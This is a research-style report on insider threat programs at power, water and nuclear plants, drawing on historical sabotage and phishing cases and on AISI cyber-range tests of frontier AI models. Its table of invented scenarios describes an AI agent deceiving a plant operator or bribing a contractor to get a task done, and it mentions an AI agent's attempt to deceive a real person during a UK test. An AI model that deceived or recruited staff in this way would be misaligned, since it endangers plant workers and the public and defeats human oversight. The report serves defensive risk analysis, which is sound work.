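# Insider Threat Programs as a Defense Against AI-Driven Deception and Recruitment of Plant Staff

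## How plants guard against their own staff, and what AI could change

An insider threat program is the set of measures an organization uses to prevent, notice and respond to harm by its own people. Power, water and nuclear plants run these programs because one employee can sometimes do what an outside attacker cannot, such as silence an alarm or approve a change to a control system. The programs were developed to deal with human threats, such as an angry technician, a clerk in debt or a contractor working for a foreign government. AI systems can now write convincing messages, keep up a conversation for weeks and carry out long tasks by themselves. It is unclear whether an AI could deceive or recruit plant staff, and whether the existing safeguards would hold if it did. No public case shows an AI system recruiting a plant operator (a person who runs or maintains plant equipment), so anyone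 judging the risk has to reason from related cases.

### Access, authority and knowledge

An insider is a person with authorized access to a facility, its systems or its sensitive information who could cause harm or help someone else cause it. This definition follows the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) guidance for nuclear sites, *Preventive and protective measures against insider threats* (2020), and fits a power station or waterworks equally well. The term includes every control-room operator, the contractor who services the pumps, the vendor with a login and the visiting inspector, and it does not imply that any of them has done anything wrong.

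Insiders have up to three advantages over outsiders: access, authority and knowledge. Access covers rooms, equipment and computer networks, which can sometimes be reached remotely. Authority is the right to carry out operations and, for some people, to direct colleagues. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the layout to expertise in procedures and alarms. An insider may need only one of these to do harm. For example, the IAEA describes a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a site but could issue a counterfeit delivery order.

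Fences, badge readers and firewalls keep out people who lack permission, but an insider already has it. Noonan, Baweja and colleagues (2021), in *Security Self-Assessment Toolkit for Nuclear Materials Facilities*, observe that most security measures aim at unauthorized access and will not stop someone who misuses access the organization granted. Camp and Williams, in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*, compared seven insider cases at nuclear and radiological facilities with ten espionage cases and found that most of the people involved used the ordinary access that came with their work. They conclude that watching for anomalies is probably not enough, because routine duties can hide the harmful act.

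Software on a distant server cannot turn a valve by hand, has no standing with the shift supervisor and may have little information about how the plant runs from day to day. An employee can supply all of that, so a remote attacker has reason to seek one out. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) warns that an adversary may find an insider the most feasible way in, even where defenses against remote intrusion are highly effective.

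### What a program contains

The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has a handbook for facilities that want to build a program. It identifies eight elements, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program*, a guide for nuclear power plants that builds on the handbook. US publications divide the subject in slightly different ways. The toolkit by Noonan and colleagues, which the same department sponsored, also has eight parts, and they give a fair outline of the whole:

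- a national legal and regulatory framework, which gives the program its basis and may define the threat to plan for
- facility management and planning, including a site security plan
- personnel security, meaning checks on people throughout their employment
- physical protection of the site
- accounting for nuclear material, so that a theft shows up in the inventory
- cybersecurity for safety, security and operating systems
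- tests and inspections of whether the measures perform as expected
- security culture, the attitudes and habits that make staff follow the rules and speak up

*Capability Building Progression of an Insider Threat Mitigation Program* (Coates, Bultz and colleagues, 2025), the companion guide for research reactors, draws on both the handbook and the toolkit and has nine headings. It groups physical protection, material accounting and cybersecurity together, and gives plant operations and program upkeep their own headings. A power or water plant that holds no nuclear material can drop material accounting and still use most of the rest.

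Three of the measures in these lists bear most directly on an employee whom someone is trying to deceive or recruit.

The first safeguard is vetting. Before granting access, an employer may check a person's criminal and financial history and test for drugs, and may repeat these checks later. The strictest forms are the personnel reliability program and access authorization. The first, which began with nuclear weapons, is a continuing medical, psychological and behavioral screening. The second is the set of checks a person must keep passing to enter sensitive parts of a US nuclear plant unescorted. At the World Institute for Nuclear Security's 2018 meeting in Abu Dhabi, 73 percent of those voting agreed that trustworthiness checks deter insiders. But the meeting's report, *Workshop on Understanding and Mitigating the Insider Threat* (2018), also records that vetted people carried out many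 of the incidents at critical facilities. One reason is that people change. According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, in the vast majority of documented cases the insider was not a threat at first but became one over time.

The two-person rule requires two qualified people to be present, or to agree, before anyone does something sensitive. This forces a lone thief to look for an accomplice. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at a Russian nuclear facility, took small quantities of highly enriched uranium while his colleagues were out of the room. Camp and Williams list a failure of the rule in his case and in one other of the seven. The rule is weaker against deception. If the same false message persuades both people, the second person's agreement adds no protection, which is a common-cause failure, where one event defeats two safeguards together.

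Monitoring covers door and computer logs as well as behavioral observation, the duty of supervisors and coworkers to notice and report worrying changes in a colleague. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the observation program at US nuclear plants as combining parts of access authorization, fitness-for-duty rules and insider mitigation. The program depends on people reporting what they see, and they often don't. *Economic Espionage*, a behavioral study by the US research organization MITRE, puts the reporting rate for insider threat incidents at no more than 39 percent. The study used three messages adapted from ones that foreign adversaries had really used, each more open about the recruiter's purpose than the last. An employee who ignores such a message has betrayed nobody, but the security office never learns that someone is approaching its staff, and the next recipient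 gets no warning.

It is hard to say how well these measures work together. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Mitigation Preventive Measures* (Landers, Spence and colleagues, 2023) notes that malicious acts by insiders appear to be rare in the nuclear industry, and describes it as an assumption that effective programs screen out, deter and detect the people who might commit them. Such acts could also be rare because few employees ever wanted to do harm and few outsiders ever asked them to. A low number of incidents during a period when outsiders rarely approached staff is weak evidence of how well the programs would work if such approaches became common.

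### Deceived or recruited, tool or agent

A deceived insider is an employee who has been misled into doing harm without knowing it. The IAEA calls this person an unwitting insider and gives the example of someone who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source. A recruited insider knowingly helps an outsider, whether for money or out of belief, fear, grievance or attachment. The distinction depends on whether the employee knows what they are doing, regardless of who the outsider is. Someone who sells a restricted document to a supposed journalist is a recruited insider even if the journalist is a chatbot.

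AI can enter in two roles. It can be a tool in the hands of a human attacker, who chooses the plant, wants the harm and uses the system to write messages or keep conversations going. Or it can be an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or email, and that turns to deceiving or paying a person because doing so would get the task done. In that role no human need have asked for the deception. Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, with an invented example of each:

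| | A human attacker uses AI as a tool | An AI agent pursues its own task |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived insider | A criminal uses a language model to pose as a pump supplier. A technician at a water plant hands over a password, thinking the request routine. | An agent needs a change that only the control room can approve. It poses as a company engineer, and the operator approves the change in good faith. |
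| Recruited insider | A foreign intelligence officer runs a chatbot that befriends power company staff online. One of them, in debt, agrees to sell internal documents. | An agent offers a contractor money to leave a computer connected against the plant's rules. The contractor knows the rule and takes the money. |

The left-hand column extends something that already happens. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center says foreign adversaries are collecting data on US organizations and their workforces on an unprecedented scale, and using advanced analysis to pick out vulnerable people. AI makes it easier to then talk to those people, but there is still a human adversary whom police or intelligence services can look for. There is much less evidence for the right-hand column, though an AI agent did try to deceive a real person during a UK test in July 2026. In such cases, the developer's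 own records may be the best place to catch the problem early, because there is no conspirator outside the system.

The employee sees none of this. In all four cells, the employee receives a message with a request, and a rule such as "call back on a number you already have" is equally useful no matter who or what sent it.

### Motives for betrayal, and which ones a stranger can work on

Intelligence services have long grouped the motives for betrayal into money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Charney, in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces this list to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. The IAEA adds revenge, which matters for plants because disgruntled workers were behind many of the known incidents of nuclear sabotage, according to Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, writing for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

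Money is the easiest motive to exploit from a distance. It figured in five of the seven nuclear cases and seven of the ten espionage cases that Camp and Williams examined, though the nuclear share may be inflated, since three of the five followed the collapse of Soviet wages. Some of these people wanted very little. Smirnov hoped to buy a stove and a refrigerator, and a temporary worker who stole uranium oxide in North Carolina hoped to take his girlfriend out to dinner. Sums that small would not show up as unexplained wealth, and almost any remote party could pay them. Criminals have also offered strangers much larger sums without needing AI. *The Cyber Insider Threat* (Eggers, 2024) recounts that in June 2021 the ransomware group LockBit openly advertised $1 million to insiders who would install its software.

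Recruiters can also appeal to ideology from a distance. PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center that keeps files on American spies, describes the case of Hassan Abujihaad, a Navy signalman who began emailing the people behind a jihadist website in London. A court convicted him in 2008 of passing on classified information. Recruiters can exploit ego and grievance with flattery and sympathy, which a chatbot can offer at any hour. A stranger can look for someone who has just missed out on a promotion. Divorce, pay cuts and the end of a contract preceded several of the betrayals in the study by Camp and Williams. Coercion is harder because the blackmailer first needs damaging information, but stolen private data could provide it without any meeting.

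It is doubtful that an AI system could use personal attachment to recruit plant staff. Of the 27 people in PERSEREC's files who were recruited into spying after 1990, friends recruited eight and relatives recruited three. An AI system would have to build that kind of trust from nothing, by text or voice, with someone trained to be suspicious.

Most betrayals do not begin with a recruiter. In the same PERSEREC group, 39 people volunteered and 27 were recruited. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders recruited or induced only 14 percent of about 1,100 malicious insiders. Only two of the seven nuclear cases had a confirmed or possible tie to an outside organization. The three samples agree, although they are small or mixed and include only people who were eventually found out.

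Recruitment's small share of cases may partly reflect how slow and dangerous the work has been for human officers, so better recruiters could still make a difference, even though willing insiders find their own way. According to the CIA's *Psychology of Espionage*, a would-be spy needs both access and an interested "customer", and AI could put a customer within reach of far more employees. This seems more likely to matter for small favors, such as a document or a password, than for sabotage, where the employee may be standing next to the equipment. Deception doesn't require the employee to have a motive. A loyal, solvent and contented operator can still believe a false instruction, and background checks don't screen for that.

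How much a past case can show about AI depends on three details. The first is who made the approach. If the employee volunteered, a tireless AI recruiter might have made no difference. The second is what the employee knew, which determines whether vetting had any chance of preventing the harm. The third is which safeguard worked or failed. A locked door or an interlock works the same way whoever is behind the attempt, while a colleague's judgment may depend on how convincing the story was.

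## Sabotage by insiders at nuclear plants: Koeberg, San Onofre and Doel

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, told Parker (2014), in *Researcher finds greatest dangers to nuclear facilities are sabotage and theft*, that researchers usually lack good unclassified detail about sabotage at nuclear plants. The best documented case is the 1982 bombing of Koeberg in South Africa, because the bomber later told his story at length. Nobody has publicly identified a culprit for the suspected tampering at San Onofre in California in 2012 or the sabotage at Doel in Belgium in 2014, so this section relies mainly on Koeberg for evidence about recruitment.

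### Koeberg, 1982

Koeberg, north of Cape Town, is Africa's only nuclear power station. A French consortium was still building it when Rodney Wilkinson, a former national fencing champion who had dropped out of university, got work there as a draftsman for one of the contractors. *Nuclear terrorism in Africa* (van Wyk, 2015), a history of the attack, reports that nobody ran a background check on him. A check could have turned up his opposition to nuclear power and his army record, which included deserting in the mid-1970s and wrecking a military truck. But the army never prosecuted him, so a search for criminal convictions would probably have missed both incidents.

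Carrim interviewed Wilkinson in 2018 and 2019 for *MK Special Operations Unit Project*, a set of interviews for a book about the sabotage unit of the African National Congress (ANC). The ANC was fighting apartheid and was banned at the time of the sabotage. Wilkinson warned that years of retelling might have shaped his memory. He says he took the job because he needed money for his family. After about 18 months he left with a copy of the building plans. He says he took them on impulse, but van Wyk writes that his girlfriend, Heather Gray, persuaded him. The couple then took the plans to Zimbabwe to offer them to the ANC.

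Wilkinson expected the ANC to send an experienced team, perhaps a Soviet one. Instead Mac Maharaj, a senior ANC figure, asked whether he would try to carry out the attack himself, and Wilkinson took about a month to agree. The ANC, which suspected he might be a government spy, vetted him and had foreign experts check the plans. Months went by without word, and Wilkinson twice had to remind his contact that the reactor's start-up date was getting close. In July 1982 he began a second job at Koeberg, this time to attack it, and again nobody vetted him for the job.

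Wilkinson's handler, Aboobaker Ismail, met him about once a month outside the country. They discussed the targets, the cover story and how Wilkinson and Gray were coping. Wilkinson had doubts every day and sometimes believed someone was following him. He credits Gray with keeping him sane.

Four bombs went off at Koeberg over roughly 24 hours on December 18 and 19, 1982, and hurt nobody. The reactors had not started up, and the bombs could not reach the uranium fuel on the site. Repairs cost almost 500 million rand, and the attack delayed construction by 18 months, according to a 1999 press report that van Wyk cites.

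The ANC claimed responsibility at once, but the police never traced the attack to Wilkinson. Wilkinson told Carrim that in 1997 a chief investigator still insisted that the ANC lacked the know-how and that the French builders had arranged the bombing to escape penalties for finishing late. A former head of Eskom, the utility, mentioned a possible link to a German militant group, but nobody has confirmed it. A newspaper named Wilkinson as the bomber in 1995. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1999) granted him amnesty on the grounds that he had acted under ANC orders.

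### San Onofre and Doel

In late October 2012, staff doing routine monitoring at San Onofre found engine coolant in the oil system of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies power for cooling if the plant loses outside electricity. According to Southern California Edison (2012), the plant's main owner, the generator was already out of service for maintenance, and the reactor it served was shut down with its fuel removed. The company told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's site inspector about the coolant on October 30. Four weeks later it reported that an internal investigation had found evidence of potential tampering.

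HuffPost's *San Onofre Nuclear Plant Investigating Possible Sabotage Of Safety System* reported that the suspect was possibly an employee, and that investigators had run tests, reviewed station logs and interviewed staff. The Associated Press' *Possible generator tampering found at nuke plant* (2012) quoted a company spokeswoman as saying the evidence was "not conclusive". Utility Dive, a trade publication, described bitter union negotiations and a steep fall in morale, which made the theory of a disgruntled employee plausible. The FBI knew of the incident, but the claim that it was taking over the investigation rests on one anonymous employee, cited at second hand in Raftery's *Despite disturbing finding, Edison seeks to restart trouble-prone nuclear facility* (2012).

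Neither the company nor the regulator appears to have published a final finding on whether it was sabotage and, if so, who was responsible. If the culprit worked there, they had presumably passed access authorization. No report mentions contact with an outsider.

At Doel 4 in 2014, someone drained oil from the turbine and concealed the act. Investigators did not identify the saboteur, whose job and vetting remain unknown. Camp and Williams list disgruntlement and ideology as speculative motives and mention a possible tie to an Islamic extremist organization. The evidence for that tie is thin, since it rests on video footage of a different Belgian nuclear facility that police found in the apartment of a suspected militant linked to the Paris attacks. The footage suggests that extremists were interested in Belgian nuclear sites but doesn't connect them to the sabotage at Doel.

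### Who makes the first move

Researchers who classify insiders by origin usually ask whether each person acted on their own initiative, was recruited by an outsider, or took the job in order to do harm. Wilkinson fits all three categories. He brought the plans to the ANC unasked, the ANC then asked him to carry out the attack, and he went back to Koeberg to do it. How researchers classify him depends on which step they treat as the beginning.

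Camp and Williams's seven nuclear cases come from a 2015 collection by King's College London and Los Alamos National Laboratory, compiled to show that malicious acts by insiders have happened. Of the seven insiders, only Wilkinson is known to have taken a job at the site in order to do harm, and only he has a confirmed tie to an outside organization. If investigators ever confirmed such a tie at Doel, the share of cases with one would double from one in seven to two in seven, so neither figure is much use as a rate. The ten espionage cases in the same review are no better for estimating a rate. Camp and Williams chose them with counterintelligence professionals to show a range of lessons. The cases run from 1941 to 2001 and include German, Turkish and Swedish spies as well as Americans, and most of the ten spies volunteered.

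Recruitment rates differ between the larger samples. Recruits made up 41 percent of the post-1990 spies in PERSEREC's sample, but 14 percent of the malicious insiders in Carnegie Mellon's. The type of crime probably explains much of the gap. A spy needs somebody to give the secrets to, while an employee who steals money or deletes files can act alone. A saboteur may or may not need outside help. Wilkinson depended on the ANC for explosives, but whoever sabotaged Doel may have needed nothing from outside.

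All of these collections also leave out less dramatic incidents. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study that counted 32 "possibly deliberate damaging acts" at 24 US reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. That is between four and five a year in one country, and none of them is among the seven nuclear cases. Small acts of damage by workers on site seem much more common than sabotage like Koeberg's, and there is little reason to think a recruiter was behind them.

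Two other gaps matter more for judging recruitment. None of the collections counts employees who turned a recruiter down. Samples of insiders who were caught also understate recruitment, by an unknown amount, if a recruit with a professional handler is harder to catch than an angry employee acting alone.

Across all sectors, unintentional mistakes made up 65 percent of insider incidents in 2024 and malicious actions 31 percent, according to *Malicious Insider Threat*, a risk summary from MRO, which oversees grid reliability in central North America. Harm done by an employee who had been deceived could easily be counted as a mistake.

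### How organizations miss the warnings

Bunn and Sagan drew ten lessons from security failures in nuclear facilities, intelligence agencies, banks and elsewhere. Several concern managers who believe insider threats exist only in other organizations. In 1984, Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, ordered a crackdown on Sikh separatists but kept her Sikh bodyguards, partly because removing them would have looked bad politically, and two of them killed her. Managers also put too much faith in background checks and tend to assume that people they like are trustworthy.

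Other lessons concern warning signs that people notice but don't act on. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombers in front of colleagues for years. His superiors gave him good reviews because removing him would have been slow and unpleasant, and they knew he was about to move to another base. Sharif Mobley worked at five US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 with unescorted access, though not to the vital areas. He called non-Muslim coworkers "infidels" and talked of holy war. The rules required coworkers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none did. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

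The guide cites a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, which found that supervisors or coworkers had noticed worrying behavior beforehand in 97 percent of cases. The study included only people who went on to attack, so judging how useful these signs are would also require knowing how many employees show them and never do anything. If a plant had 1,000 employees, including one saboteur, and 5 percent of staff worried their colleagues, the saboteur would very likely be among those 50 people, but the other 49 would be harmless. The same caution applies to the finding that 92 percent of the attacks followed a dismissal, dispute, demotion or similar setback at work, because many employees who never attack also have such setbacks.

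Koeberg fits the lessons about warning signs well, with some complications. During his first job, Wilkinson talked so openly about his dislike of nuclear power that he expected the police to suspect him as soon as the bombs went off. During the second, guards caught him drinking vodka in an area his badge did not cover. Camp and Williams write that his drunkenness went unreported. Wilkinson says the guards took him to the guardhouse, where the man in charge knew him from the squash club, and he carried on working. Drinking was common on the site, and the guards seem to have treated the incident as ordinary misbehavior. That was understandable, but they missed the warning sign that he was in the wrong area.

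Koeberg's managers may have expected an attack. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian quotes a Koeberg executive, Paul Semark, as saying that they had even identified December 16, 1982, as the likely date. Wilkinson finished placing the bombs one day later. Semark's claim appeared in a later book on the plant's history and may reflect hindsight. Managers had laughed off an ANC claim of responsibility for a small fire at the plant in July 1982. If Semark was right, they foresaw an attack but failed to connect the threat with anyone on the plant's payroll. About 5,000 people were working on the site, many of them for subcontractors, and Wilkinson doubts that anyone looked into whom the subcontractors hired. MRO describes a milder form of this weakness at utilities today, which increasingly use contractors who may not be subject to the same controls as employees.

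The Koeberg case shows less about background checks than it may seem to. Bunn and Sagan argue that checks often fail to catch people, but in this case there was no check. The tighter security before start-up did have some effect. Wilkinson gave up on one intended target because a guard he had never seen before seemed to be watching him.

San Onofre bears on a different lesson, that disgruntled employees are a danger and that managers can reduce it fairly cheaply by treating people well and acting on complaints. Low morale may well have played a part there, but it affected the whole workforce, so managers could not have used it to pick out one person to watch. A routine equipment check found the coolant, and would have done so whoever had put it there and for whatever reason. This supports Bunn and Sagan's advice to work on prevention but also plan for it to fail.

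The lessons cannot be tested properly on Doel because nobody knows how the saboteur did it. Camp and Williams list failures of access control and of the two-person rule, but mark them as assumed. Bunn and Sagan may also have simplified Koeberg somewhat. They say the bombing appears to have been intended to send a message to management, but the Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the ANC ordered it as part of a campaign against the government. The difference matters because better treatment of staff might calm an angry employee, but would not have changed Wilkinson's politics.

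### Willing people or able recruiters

As far as anyone knows, outsiders have very rarely recruited someone to sabotage a nuclear plant. Perhaps almost no employee would agree to it, or perhaps more would agree but hardly anyone has asked them. AI could help outsiders ask, but it would not make willing employees more common unless it could also persuade unwilling ones.

The effect of AI on recruitment depends heavily on which explanation is right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose recruiters approach 50 plant employees a year and one employee in 5,000 would agree. They would get about one recruit a century. If AI let them approach 50,000 people a year, including staff at other kinds of plant, they would get ten recruits a year. But if only one person in ten million would agree, the same 50,000 approaches would produce one recruit every 200 years. With only 50 approaches a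 year, recruits would be so rare at either rate that we could not tell from past cases which rate is correct. Records of refused approaches would help, but employees often don't report them.

The individual cases give weak evidence that willing people have been easier to find than recruiters. Wilkinson and his friends had been thinking about sabotage for some time before they turned to the ANC. He had handed over the plans by March 1981 but did not meet the man who would direct him until April 1982, and the ANC was responsible for almost all of the delay. Leonid Smirnov, the Russian engineer who stole uranium, got the idea from a newspaper story about nuclear theft and needed no recruiter. Mobley had access to five plants and expressed his views openly, and Bunn and Sagan mention no attempt to exploit that access. According to MRO, an employee at a nuclear plant in Ontario posted online about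 the plant's security vulnerabilities in early 2024 and now faces a charge under a law against passing such information to foreign entities or terrorist groups. A recruiter searching the internet might have found those posts as easily as the authorities did.

These people all either acted without a recruiter or were inclined to act before one reached them. The three sabotage cases give no evidence that a recruiter can turn a contented employee into a saboteur. Sagan told Parker that the nuclear industry needs more research on how terrorist organizations recruit people. He also credited US personnel reliability programs with keeping the number of serious cases low. If he is right, screening has been removing some of the willing people a recruiter would look for.

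An AI system could have done part of what the ANC did for Wilkinson. It could have answered him within minutes instead of months, gone over his cover story and let him talk about his fears every night. Without people to help, it could not have buried explosives for him to collect or given him somewhere to live afterwards. Trust would also have been a problem. Ismail later said he thought he was walking into a trap when he went to their first meeting. A recruiter who works through software does not run that risk, but the employee still does, and has even less chance of finding out who the recruiter is.

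## Deceiving utility staff: the Ukrainian grid, Korea Hydro and Wolf Creek

Recruited sabotage may have stayed rare because few employees are willing to take part, but their unwillingness gives no protection against deception. The usual method at utilities is phishing, or sending messages that trick recipients into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or taking an action. Human attackers ran three well-known phishing campaigns against electricity companies between 2014 and 2017, before language models could write such messages. The damage depended largely on whether the intruders could get from office computers to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment.

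### Ukraine, 2015

On December 23, 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies in Ukraine. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power outage, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, E-ISAC.

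According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six Russian military intelligence officers, the preparations began in late spring 2015 with phishing emails to the companies' IT staff and system administrators. The officers may have chosen these targets because an administrator's login usually gives access to more of a network than a control-room operator's does. The emails carried ordinary-looking office documents that, when opened, prompted the recipient to switch on a feature that let hidden software run. Investigators found the same malicious software at all three companies.

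In March 2016 ICS-CERT, a US government team that handles attacks on industrial systems, wrote in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that the attackers had used genuine logins "obtained via unknown means". The prosecutors later alleged that software delivered by phishing had stolen the logins. That is the most likely explanation, though no court has tested it.

The intruders used the stolen logins to cross from the office network to the control network. SANS and E-ISAC describe the barrier between the two as weak. The remote connections seem to have required only a password, and apparently nobody was continuously watching the control network for unusual activity. The intruders may have had six months or more to study it. On the day of the attack, they opened circuit breakers through the companies' own control software. They also flooded one company's call center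 with thousands of calls so that customers could not report outages.

Staff switched to manual operation and restored power within hours, but two months later the companies were still running their networks with restrictions. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers. Manual operation helped again in December 2016, when an attack on a transmission company cut power in Kyiv for about an hour. In a conference talk on that attack, Slowik (2018) said the utility began restoring power within 30 minutes of switching to manual operation. A utility without enough trained crews to work its substations by hand would not have this protection.

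### Korea Hydro, 2014

Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power runs South Korea's nuclear plants. In December 2014 someone posing online as an anti-nuclear group published internal company documents, including plant diagrams and employees' personal details, and threatened to cause damage unless three reactors shut down by Christmas. Christmas passed without an attack on the reactors. In March 2015 South Korean prosecutors blamed North Korea, which denied involvement.

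The prosecutors counted 5,986 phishing emails to 3,571 employees over four days. The attached malware infected only eight computers, about one for every 450 recipients, and wiped the disks of five. Most employees may not have opened the attachments, or filters may have caught them first, but the totals don't show which. The plants' control systems were separate from the office network, and the prosecutors found no effect on the reactors' operation or safety.

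The leaked documents seem to have come from an earlier theft. The prosecutors believed the hackers had collected them from the email accounts of people connected with the company, such as staff at partner firms. Better judgment among Korea Hydro's own employees would not have prevented that theft, and a utility has less control over how its partners train and supervise their staff.

### Wolf Creek, 2017

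Wolf Creek is a nuclear power plant in Kansas. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) of three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, describes the campaign against the plant's operating company in unusual detail, though the charges remain unproven. The officers and their colleagues allegedly sent phishing emails to more than 3,300 accounts at over 500 companies and other organizations, most of them in the energy sector, between late February and the end of May 2017.

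Eight Wolf Creek employees received ten nearly identical emails. Seven of the employees got their first within about five minutes of each other on the morning of May 5. The hackers chose people likely to have access to control systems or to data about those systems, and posed as an engineer looking for work, with a résumé attached. They sent the emails from accounts they had created inside a real construction company's email system, so the sender's address would have passed a quick check.

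Many recipients at US organizations opened the attachment. In most cases the hackers gained little, because the organization's firewall blocked the outgoing connection that would have delivered the employee's login details, or defenders stepped in before anyone could use them. At Wolf Creek, however, the hackers got into one employee's account on May 11 and used it dozens of times over the following week. From there they collected more logins and got into the account of an employee who was not among the eight they had emailed. They used that account until about May 29.

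The hackers reached computers on Wolf Creek's business network, which had no direct connection to the plant's control equipment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. That separation was therefore the most important barrier, but it is unclear how hard the hackers tried to get past it. Prosecutors say they wanted lasting access that Russia could use later if it wished. They had less than three weeks inside Wolf Creek's network, while the attackers in Ukraine had six months or more.

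Later that year the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity branch said that no cyber event had yet harmed the safe or secure operation of a nuclear power plant. Nuclear Energy Insider's *Nuclear operators urged to tackle growing threat from cyber attack emails* includes his comment and the view of Scott Zimmerman, a cybersecurity specialist at a nonprofit research group, who called targeted phishing the largest threat to nuclear operators.

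### Honest employees and large numbers

Zimmerman advised training staff, for example with harmless mock phishing emails, and quoted a saying that "people make bad firewalls, but they are trainable". A simple calculation supports both halves of the saying. If eight people receive a harmful file and each independently has a 10 percent chance of opening it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. Training that halves the individual risk to 5 percent lowers this to 34 percent. But with 3,571 recipients, as at Korea Hydro, even an individual risk of one in a thousand leaves a 97 percent chance that somebody opens the file.

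AI can write a different message for each recipient, using public information about that person's work. But better writing may not change campaigns like these very much. The Wolf Creek hackers succeeded with ten near-copies of one email, and a firewall that blocks an outgoing connection does so no matter how convincing the email was. Persuasion matters more when an attacker needs a particular person to do something specific, such as approving a change to a control system.

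Loyalty checks, however frequent, do not prevent this kind of harm, because a deceived insider never chooses to betray the employer. Reading job applications is ordinary work, and a diligent employee may open more of them than a careless one. Behavioral observation is little better, since the deception can be over in minutes and leaves coworkers with no change to notice. Personnel reliability screening might have the side benefit of keeping a few exhausted or intoxicated people out of jobs where they would be easier to fool.

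An intruder who steals a login also gains the trust that the employer placed in its owner. In the Kansas intrusion, the hacker's activity appeared to come from an employee whom the company had good reason to trust. A quick report from that employee could have shortened the intrusion, though they may never have realized anything was wrong. This is a reason to treat honest mistakes separately from misconduct, since employees who expect a loyalty investigation over a bad click are more likely to close the file without reporting it.

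### Breaking in without anyone's help

In Ukraine and at Wolf Creek, attackers got into office networks by deceiving staff. An attacker with a capable AI may not need an employee, because AI systems have become very good at finding a way into such networks by themselves.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that AISI thought would take a person 20 hours. By December two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This network had stronger security controls, and its designers had not deliberately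 left a way in.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. A utility cannot count on attackers being unable to afford that.

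The test conditions favored the models in some ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The safeguards would hinder an ordinary customer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests when testers tried to get around its safeguards, although a determined attacker can keep trying or use a different model. A larger limitation for judging the risk to plants is that, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy simulates an enterprise network, which is closer to the business network the hackers reached at Wolf Creek than to the control systems they did not reach.

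A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The security company Frenos asked ten unnamed models to plan attacks on industrial systems. Three of them produced successful plans in about 90 percent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered advanced did so in only 18 to 32 percent, as Sabin (2026) reported in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*. Frenos tested only planning, and it gave the models information about their targets. An outsider would have to get that information from somewhere, possibly from an employee.

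Attackers are already using AI against utilities. In August 2026 US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that is common in critical infrastructure and had played a key role in attacks on American water systems. In some towns the hackers affected water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, also cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days without affecting the wider power supply. The type of plant and the devices involved were still unknown. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise these attacks require, but that the weaknesses were old. As far as the reports go, the attacks on water systems exploited a device and did not require deceiving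 staff.

Hackers could also reach plant equipment directly before AI. In an earlier phase of the campaign that later hit Wolf Creek, the same Russian unit hid malicious software in a supplier's legitimate updates. The U.S. Department of Justice says a copy was found on a control device at a U.S. power plant. Someone at the plant presumably installed the update, trusting a supplier they had good reason to trust. This got the hackers closer to plant controls than the emails to Wolf Creek did.

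The objection is mostly right about attackers who only want to get into a utility's office network. Phishing is still cheap and will probably continue, but even a company that trained every employee to ignore it would remain exposed.

### Steps that still need a person

Getting into an office network is only part of an attack on a plant. If the control network is truly isolated, someone has to carry a file across the gap or connect an unauthorized computer. Some equipment can be operated only in person. Other changes need approval from an operator, who may notice that a request makes no sense. Software can sometimes get around these obstacles, for example through a forgotten connection to a supposedly isolated network, but better hacking does not remove them.

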